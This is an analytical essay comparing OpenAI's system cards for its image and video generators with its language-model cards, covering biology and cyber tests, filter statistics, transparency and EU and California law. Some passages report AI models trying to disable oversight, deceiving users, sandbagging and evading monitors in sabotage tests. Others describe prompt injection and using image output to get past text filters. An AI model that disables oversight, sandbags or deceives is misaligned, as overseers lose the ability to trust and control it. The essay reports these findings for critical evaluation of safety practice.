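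In April 2025, three weeks after the addendum, OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from its tracked categories. Under the new version, a risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

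Persuasion fits these criteria less well than biological weapons. A pandemic can begin with one release of a pathogen, while a propaganda campaign usually needs many messages over time, which gives platforms and journalists a chance to respond. But a convincing fake video published the night before an election could mislead voters before anyone has checked it.

The revision affected generators more than language models because it removed persuasion. The three remaining categories all concerned abilities that OpenAI had considered outside a video generator's scope.

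The Sora 2 card, published that September, has no Preparedness section, and OpenAI does not explain why. The new model had synchronised sound, so a video could show a procedure while a voice explained it. OpenAI also advertised more accurate physics and sharper realism. Any of these could make an instructional video more useful. Red teamers tested "wrongdoing" along with other prohibited subjects, but none of the card's six scores covers wrongdoing, weapons or illicit instructions.

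The Sora 2 system card includes a score for political persuasion, but it measures only the filters, which blocked 95.52% of prohibited videos. The score doesn't measure how much the remaining videos would influence viewers or their votes. It also leaves out permitted videos, which can persuade people too.

ChatGPT Images 1.5 followed in December 2025, apparently without a system card. OpenAI therefore seems to have published no weapons test of a generator between DALL·E 3 in October 2023 and Images 2.0 in April 2026. During that time, its image models became able to edit photographs, follow detailed instructions and draw legible text and diagrams.

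### Images 2.0: an expert finds some useful pictures

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biological toxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert assessed the results and, in a limited number of cases, judged the pictures accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks.

This reversed the main finding on DALL·E 3, whose pictures had been too inaccurate to be useful. Images 2.0 could render dense text, and its thinking mode could research a subject on the web before drawing. OpenAI does not report whether the expert's concerns arose in instant mode, thinking mode or both. The mode matters because a picture based on a web search may mostly rearrange publicly available information, while one based on the model's own knowledge would point to a risk in the model itself.

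The size of the finding is also hard to judge, because OpenAI does not give the number of prompts or pictures or define "limited cases". It consulted one expert, so it is unclear how far other specialists would agree. The expert assessed the pictures but did not watch novices use them. Even a correct diagram may leave out the practical skill a procedure requires, which OpenAI allows for by writing "potentially".

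OpenAI responded by safeguarding Images 2.0 as if it had High capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had the safety reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs. If the model flags any image, generation stops. The check includes uploads, so a user can't supply a half-finished protocol diagram and ask for the missing steps.

In a slower process, reasoning models with advanced biological knowledge review conversations for patterns of misuse, and human reviewers help enforce the rules. OpenAI had already used this process for text, and it added signals from the image check. Combining the two makes sense because a person who asks one biological question in words and the next as a picture might look harmless in either record alone.

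OpenAI assembled 772 images in this risk category to test the immediate blocking. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar system for text, but gives no figures for either system. The set was large enough to measure recall fairly precisely. If the filter caught 95% of 772 forbidden images, for example, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points.

Precision is harder to interpret, because measuring it requires some harmless images that the filter might flag by mistake. If all 772 were forbidden, every flag would be correct and precision would be 100%, however often the filter blocked ordinary biology images. OpenAI may have included borderline harmless images or used a separate set. Without that detail, readers can't tell from the card how often the filter blocks harmless images such as a teacher's diagram of a virus.

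OpenAI dealt with the other two categories by arguing that image models cannot create and execute code in a way that would allow someone to scale up cyberattacks or enable AI self-improvement. This argument depends on the model being unable to execute code, because a model that draws dense text can draw lines of code, which a user can copy into a file and run. Getting code this way would be slower and more error-prone than asking a language model, which is a good reason to expect little added risk, but the card does not give that reason.

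### Images 2.5: exam answers inside pictures

Five months later, for Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the cyber capabilities it had previously dismissed. It gave the image models existing cyber and biology tests for language models and had them answer in pictures. Each picture had to contain a "scratchpad" with the model's reasoning, followed by a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, using the tests' original criteria.

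For example, if a question asked which of four enzymes cuts DNA at a certain point, the model would produce an image with several lines of reasoning and "Answer: C" at the bottom. The grader would check only the C. Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out the steps, and the scratchpad was presumably meant to help the image models in the same way.

The scratchpad may not have helped them as much. A language model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the answer can build on the reasoning. If Images 2.5 is a diffusion model, it works on the whole picture at once, so the scratchpad might contribute little to the answer.

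Neither Sunburst nor Flare crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI. The card does not name the tests, give the number of questions or report any scores, so readers cannot tell whether a model fell just below the threshold or answered almost nothing correctly.

Drawing errors could also hide knowledge. To take invented numbers, if a model could answer 70% of the questions but drew only 90% of its answers correctly, and the two kinds of error were independent, its score would be

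0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

The model would then fall on the safe side of a 65% threshold because of how it renders text. OpenAI recognises a broader form of this problem in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people might get from it in real use.

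The results are compatible with the expert's finding on Images 2.0, because the September tests measured what the image model could answer by itself, while the expert assessed whether its pictures could help someone. A model could fail a hard biology exam and still lay out a protocol clearly if the user, a web search or another model supplied the content.

The last possibility matters because the generator works inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months before the Images 2.5 card, treats all three language models in the family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If such a model plans a picture, the result could contain knowledge that Sunburst and Flare lack. The Images 2.5 card does not make clear whether a language model was involved in the tests. Scores for the image models alone would not show how risky the combined product is.

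OpenAI kept the High-level biological safeguards as a precaution. It had used similar reasoning for language models. In a passage preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that its model had reached that level and chose to be cautious.

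OpenAI retested the biological filter and once more called the results comparable to those for text. This time the card omits even the number of images tested. OpenAI took no equivalent precaution for cybersecurity, and it continued to dismiss the risk of AI self-improvement, saying that image models cannot create and execute code in the way self-improvement would require.

The general safety results give only a rough idea of how often practical instructions for serious crimes reach users. The most relevant of the nine policy areas is violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, which the card does not define. The percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts in which six to eight unsafe pictures per model reached the user. Some of these pictures may have contained instructions, but the card does not show whether any concerned a weapon.

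### Images 2.6: animation and new file types

The short description of the Images 2.6 system card from OpenAI does not make clear whether the company repeated the biology and cyber tests. Arab 48's account covers the tests for prohibited content and the difficulty of checking animations, but does not mention the Preparedness Framework.

Two of the new features could affect such tests. One is animation, which can show a movement or a sequence of steps that a still diagram has to indicate with arrows. Some laboratory techniques are hard to learn from text because they depend on such movements, though a short loop can show only a little and the model would have to get the movement right.

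Arab 48 reports that developers can also export graphics as SVG files. An SVG file is text that describes shapes for a computer to draw. It can also contain scripts, small programs that run when someone opens the file in a web browser. The export feature may produce only shapes, but OpenAI's earlier claim that image models cannot create and execute code applies less clearly to an image model that can output text files. A short test could show whether the feature ever produces scripts.

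### How strong is the case for an exemption?

The best reason to exempt generators from some tests is that they can't act. OpenAI's governance framework describes the higher tiers of cyber risk mainly in terms of automation, where a model carries out an attack from start to finish, or finds and exploits unknown weaknesses without human help. A picture can't do either. At most, it might contain advice or code for a person to use, and OpenAI places help with known attack methods in the lowest tier. The argument is even stronger for self-improvement, which requires a model to do research over long periods.

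Testing picture generators also leaves a laboratory's limited number of biosecurity specialists less time to test language models that can answer follow-up questions and use tools. If a generator has no knowledge beyond that of a language model OpenAI has already tested, a second full round of tests may reveal little.

For biology, however, the exemption rests on the assumption that knowledge is less dangerous in an image than in text. The expert's review of Images 2.0 gives some reason to doubt this. A diagram can show how parts fit together or the correct order of steps, and a novice may find it easier to follow than text.

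Image generation could also let users bypass the safeguards for text. For example, ChatGPT might refuse to write out a dangerous procedure, but a user might get it to produce a poster with the same procedure in small print. A filter applied only to ChatGPT's written replies would miss it, because the words exist only as pixels. This risk exists if images are checked less strictly than text, even if the generator contains no more knowledge than the language model. Testing the image filters is therefore worthwhile even when the model's knowledge is below the High threshold.

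How much a picture adds is still uncertain. OpenAI's governance framework gives "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" as an example of the lowest tier of weapons risk. The next tier covers meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, which is close to the Preparedness Framework's definition of High in biology. Its examples resemble talking to an expert, including getting help with fixing problems. A single infographic seems closer to the lower tier. Uploading a photograph of a failed attempt and receiving a marked-up correction is closer to the higher tier, so a realistic test would have to include several rounds of editing.

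OpenAI's choice for Images 2.0 and 2.5 is a sensible compromise. Applying the stricter biological safeguards is less of a burden than proving exactly how dangerous the pictures are, provided that the filters don't block much legitimate science. The arguments OpenAI made for Sora now look weaker. In December 2024 it treated scientific knowledge as beyond a video generator's scope, but 16 months later an expert found potentially useful biological information in the output of Images 2.0. Because Images 2.0 was a newer and different type of system, this does not show that Sora was dangerous, but it does show that claims about what generators cannot do need checking with each new model.

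The exemption is hardest to defend for persuasion because persuasion, unlike code or biology, depends directly on making pictures and video look real, which is what generators do best. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but its governance framework covers the subject again because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that companies must assess. The governance framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

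The framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. Monitoring has an advantage for influence operations because a campaign may consist of hundreds of unremarkable pictures posted from different accounts, and testing the pictures individually would not reveal the pattern.

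But monitoring can only begin once people are using the model, and much of the harm may happen on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI sees little. OpenAI could use monitoring to find out who is running a campaign and also run persuasion experiments to estimate how much each picture changes people's beliefs.

It is also unclear whether the governance framework covers the image models. The framework applies to frontier models under California law and to general-purpose models with systemic risk under EU law. Both definitions depend partly on how much computing power was used in training, which OpenAI does not give in any of the generator cards.

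## How do these cards compare with OpenAI's language-model cards?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT when DALL·E 3 came out, is about 60 pages long. The DALL·E 3 card, published seven months later, is 22 pages long. The table pairs four generator cards with the language-model card closest to each in date or subject.

| Generator card | Length | Language-model card | Length |
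|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | 22 pages | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 60 pages |
| Sora, December 2024 | Web page of about 4,000 words | o1, December 2024 | About 50 pages |
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | 13 pages | GPT-4o, August 2024 | About 30 pages |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | 6 pages | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 60 pages |

The generator cards have become shorter, which has widened the gap between them and the language-model cards. DALL·E 3's card was more than a third as long as GPT-4's, but Sora 2's was a tenth as long as GPT-5's. The Images 2.0 card has five pages, and the Images 2.5 card has seven, not counting its cover. The language-model cards did not grow steadily over the same period. GPT-4o's was about half as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-5's only returned to GPT-4's length.

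More recently, OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable language model, on 3 September 2026 and the card for Images 2.5 on 8 September. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the Astra card, is about half as long as the entire Images 2.5 card.

Page counts are a crude measure, since six of the 22 pages in the DALL·E 3 card contain references and extra pictures. The GPT-4o addendum is shorter but has 14 tables of results, compared with three in the DALL·E 3 card. The amount of measurement in the generator cards rose until March 2025 and fell afterwards.

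| Card | Training data | Outside testers | Tables of results | Uncertainty | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Two sentences on sources | 16 named people | 3: sexual-content classifier, prompt rewriting | None | Red teaming covers only some risks |
| Sora | A section listing three kinds of source | 20 named people and Scale AI | 3: minors, nudity, elections | None | Age classifier may be racially biased |
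| GPT-4o image generation | None in the addendum | Unnamed people and Scale AI | 14: safety stack, minors, bias, risk areas | None | Errors about age; remaining bias |
| Sora 2 | One paragraph | Unnamed people | 1: six content categories | None | Some violations may get through |
| Images 2.0 | None | One unnamed expert | 1: whole safety stack | None, but raw counts | Test prompts are not typical |
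| Images 2.5 | One paragraph | None mentioned | 2: overall and by policy area | Significance tests | A separate paragraph |

The cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 also omit the kind of examples found in the DALL·E 3 card. That card illustrates many of the model's faults with the prompt and the resulting picture, sometimes next to the improved version's picture, so readers can judge whether OpenAI's idea of "racy" is too strict or too lax. Without such examples, nobody outside the company can inspect the judgements behind the later cards' percentages.

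### Training data

OpenAI gave the most detail about training data for the first Sora. It listed public datasets and web crawls, material from partners, and "human data", which it described as feedback from AI trainers, red teamers and employees. It also commissioned some datasets. OpenAI filtered every dataset for explicit, violent and otherwise sensitive material before training.

The Sora 2 card replaces this section with a shorter paragraph of standard wording, most of which the Images 2.5 card repeats. OpenAI says Sora 2's training data includes information that "our users" provide or generate, a source not listed for the first Sora. It does not explain whether this means ratings, prompts or uploaded photographs, which matters to someone who has uploaded family pictures. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adds that it filters the data to reduce the amount of personal information.

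The GPT-4o addendum has no section on training data. VentureBeat wrote at the launch that OpenAI had not said precisely what it trained the image generator on, and guessed that the data included many artworks taken from the web. The original GPT-4o card provides some of this information, since it covers a model trained on text, sound and images together, and its list of sources resembles the one in Sora's card. Images 2.0 has no such base card. OpenAI doesn't describe it as part of a particular language model, and its own card doesn't discuss training data.

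The language-model cards contain little more detail about training data. OpenAI declined to give details of GPT-4's training data in 2023, citing competition and safety, and the GPT-5 card describes its data in nearly the same standard paragraph as the Sora 2 card. OpenAI has become less specific about data across its products, not only its image and video generators.

### Outside testers

The two lists of named red teamers, for DALL·E 3 and Sora, have three people in common: Kelly Bare, Matthew Groh and Kate Turetsky. Naming testers lets readers look up their expertise. Groh, for example, researches how well people recognise deepfakes. Journalists can also ask a named tester whether the card describes the work fairly.

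For GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI mentions only the firm Scale AI and vetted members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside specialists. For Sora 2, it mentions only the network. There may be good reasons to leave out testers' names, since people who test for extremist or sexual material can face harassment. OpenAI could still have given the number of testers, their fields and the hours they worked, as it did in part for Sora.

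OpenAI also learned about the early generators from trial users. For Sora, it drew on red teamers and on more than 500,000 requests from over 300 users in more than 60 countries. The DALL·E 3 card includes findings from an early trial. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI writes that it has studied how harms appear in actual use, but it reports none of the results.

More importantly, the language-model cards include findings by outside organisations. For the GPT-4 card, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, contributed to the cards for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5. The cards present their work in separate passages, so readers can distinguish their conclusions from OpenAI's. The generator cards have no such passages. Scale AI helped to test Sora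 and GPT-4o image generation, but OpenAI reported Scale AI's findings as part of its own account.

### Uncertainty

Images 2.5 was the first generator whose card included significance tests. It had a lower rate of unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but the tests did not show that the difference was a real improvement.

OpenAI reported uncertainty for a language model 21 months before it did so for a generator. The o1 card of December 2024 gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its capability tests and warns that they can understate the uncertainty when a test has few questions. The Sora card, published four days later, gives no confidence intervals.

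Readers can sometimes work out the uncertainty themselves. If a filter catches a share p of n forbidden pictures, a rough 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The filters for Images 2.0 caught 658 of 685 forbidden pictures in instant mode, or 96.1% ± 1.5 points. The margin accounts for sampling error, but not for grader errors or differences between the test prompts and real ones.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for Sora 2, because the card gives no counts for individual categories. Its 99.70% score for self-harm could mean one miss in 333 videos or ten in 3,330, and the smaller test would be much weaker evidence.

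The Sora card also omits results for some of the evaluations it mentions. It lists nudity, deceptive election content, self-harm and violence among the areas OpenAI evaluated. It gives scores for the first two and for OpenAI's under-18 classifier, but none for self-harm or violence.

In the two-sentence limitations paragraph of the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI warns that results for policy areas with different sample sizes differ in precision. But it leaves out the sample sizes, so readers can't use the warning to decide which rows to trust. The Images 2.0 card has no limitations paragraph, but its results are easier to check because it includes raw counts.

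### Subjects that only the language-model cards cover

Most of the material in the language-model cards concerns behaviour that OpenAI has not tested in its generators. For the o1 card, Apollo Research gave the model a goal and led it to believe that it was being watched and would be shut down for pursuing that goal. o1 tried to disable the oversight in 5% of these tests. The GPT-5 card reports rates of deception, such as claiming to have done something the model had not done. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate fell from 4.8% of answers with the earlier o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI also tested GPT-4o image generation on prompts meant to reflect real use, but the content tests in the cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 used only hostile prompts.

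Much of the concern with Astra is whether OpenAI can still supervise it. Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and software monitors that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose without being noticed, it succeeded, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in sabotage tests. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

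These tests would make little sense for DALL·E 3, which has no goals to conceal and takes no actions. But some language-model tests would suit the newer image products. Astra's evaluation covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model reading it. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 reads web pages before it draws, so hidden instructions might alter the picture, but the Images 2.0 card has no test of this.

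Another gap is factual accuracy. OpenAI measures how often its language models make false statements, but the Images 2.5 card includes no measure of the better "infographic accuracy" it advertises in its first paragraph. A poster with the wrong dose of a medicine breaks none of the content rules the card tests, though it could do more harm than many images that break them.

OpenAI also treats the two kinds of card differently after publication. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log, which OpenAI used six days after the release to record a fuller explanation of the limits of its alignment tests, including that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The Sora card still has what appear to be two swapped accuracy figures for its under-18 classifier.

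### Why the cards differ

One explanation is that the harms are different. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step, which an image cannot do, so it is reasonable to spend more pages on Astra. This explains well why the generator cards never covered subjects such as sabotage and self-directed hacking.

Differences in harms do not explain why the generator cards cover some subjects less than they used to. Pictures of children, stereotypes and artists' styles are mainly risks of image generators, yet OpenAI published less about these subjects as its products became more capable. If the cards' contents depended only on the harms, these subjects should have taken up more space as the pictures improved.

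Another possibility is that OpenAI does not repeat what an earlier card covers. There is direct evidence for this. OpenAI wrote the GPT-4o document as an addendum, the Sora 2 card refers to the first Sora card for child safety, and the Images 2.5 card refers to the foundations of Images 2.0's safety stack. Short supplements are common for language models too. In November 2026, three of the eight newest documents on OpenAI's safety website were addenda to cards for other models.

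Referring to an earlier card works well for describing safeguards that have not changed, but less well when the product has changed. The first Sora was for adults only and did not allow uploads of real children, while Sora 2 admitted teenagers and had to handle possible minors in cameos. The older card could not describe how the safeguards worked in those cases. The Images 2.5 card refers readers to the Images 2.0 card for the foundations of its safety stack, and that card refers them to Images 1.5, which has no known card.

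An earlier card's test results apply to a new model even less reliably than its descriptions do. A bias score for GPT-4o does not show how Images 2.5 draws doctors, because OpenAI changed the model. OpenAI accepts this for language models. It published what it calls "a detailed report" on the GPT-5.6 family's safety risks, even though that family's predecessors also had long cards.

The remaining possibility is that OpenAI puts less effort into documenting products it does not regard as frontier models, those at the leading edge of general capability. The lack of a card for Images 1.5 fits this explanation, particularly as OpenAI was in a hurry to catch up with Google, and so does the difference in how the o1 and Sora cards treat uncertainty. The two Sora cards are harder to explain this way. OpenAI called the ability to simulate the real world an important milestone towards artificial general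 intelligence, and it tested the first Sora for months. It described Sora 2 as a further step in the same direction, yet gave it a card less than half as long.

Some of the testing in the newest image cards is more rigorous than much of what the DALL·E 3 card reports. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had a grader judge each picture 10 times. For Images 2.5, it ran a paired comparison with the previous model and adapted biology and cyber tests from its language models. OpenAI seems to have shifted its effort towards automated tests and severe harms, and away from bias, age classification and accounts of what testers saw.

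All three explanations are probably partly true. The difference in harms explains most of the gap in length, and references to earlier cards explain some of the missing descriptions. Neither explains why OpenAI stopped publishing measurements it had already shown it could make for pictures. Lower priority is the most likely reason, but the evidence is circumstantial because OpenAI has not explained how it decides what goes into a card. It may also have run these tests without publishing the results.

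### Assessments by outside researchers

No known outside study examines OpenAI's generator cards as a group. NewsGuard, WIRED and others independently tested what Sora and ChatGPT did, but not whether the cards described the products adequately.

The closest comparison is the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The first edition, in October 2023, assessed one flagship model per company. Stability AI scored 47 for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, and OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4. These scores suggest that a company can document an image model about as fully as a language model, but the index did not assess DALL·E 3.

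Image-generation companies can also score poorly. In the 2025 edition, Midjourney tied with xAI for last place, at 14 points. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not how good the underlying test was, so a card with a flawed evaluation can score higher than a card with no evaluation.

*Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2023), by Charlotte Bird, Eddie Ungless and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, provides a checklist better suited to generators. It lists 22 types of risk, from biased data to deliberate misuse. OpenAI cites the paper in the DALL·E 3 card when it warns that red teaming is not a comprehensive assessment of risk. Scoring each generator card against the list would show which risks OpenAI stopped covering, and when.

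### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has documentation rules for general-purpose models, which can include image and video generators. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. The state has a separate law on marking AI-generated media.

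| Rule | Training threshold | What the company must document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ calculations, as a guide | Design, training and testing; copyright policy; summary of training content | Regulators on request, and developers who build on the model; the public gets the summary |
| EU, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ calculations, as a presumption | Also risk assessments, adversarial tests and serious incidents | Mainly regulators |
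| California, frontier models | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Intended uses, restrictions and types of output; large companies add their assessments of catastrophic risk | The public |

Outsiders can't place OpenAI's generators in this table with confidence because they don't know how much computation OpenAI used. A leading image generator could plausibly exceed the lowest EU threshold, which is a thousandth of California's. If Images 2.5 does, OpenAI must give regulators far more information than its seven-page card contains, including the model's architecture, the computation used and an estimate of its energy consumption. Most of this information would stay confidential.

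The public summary of training content would be the biggest change for outsiders. Under the Commission's template, a company lists its main datasets, states whether it used data from its users, and lists the most heavily used 10% of the web domains it crawled. The standard paragraph in the Images 2.5 card would fall well short of that. The requirement to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until August 2027. OpenAI appears to have withdrawn DALL·E 3 and the first Sora before the 2027 deadline.

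California's law is closer to the system cards in form, since it lets a company publish the required information in one. A large company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

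A stand-alone image generator probably falls below the threshold. The answer is less clear for a generator built into a frontier language model, as GPT-4o's was, because the law also covers substantially modified versions of frontier models. Even if the law applies, it does not require a company to report on deepfakes, sexual content, stereotypes or the treatment of children's photographs, which were the main subjects of the early generator cards.
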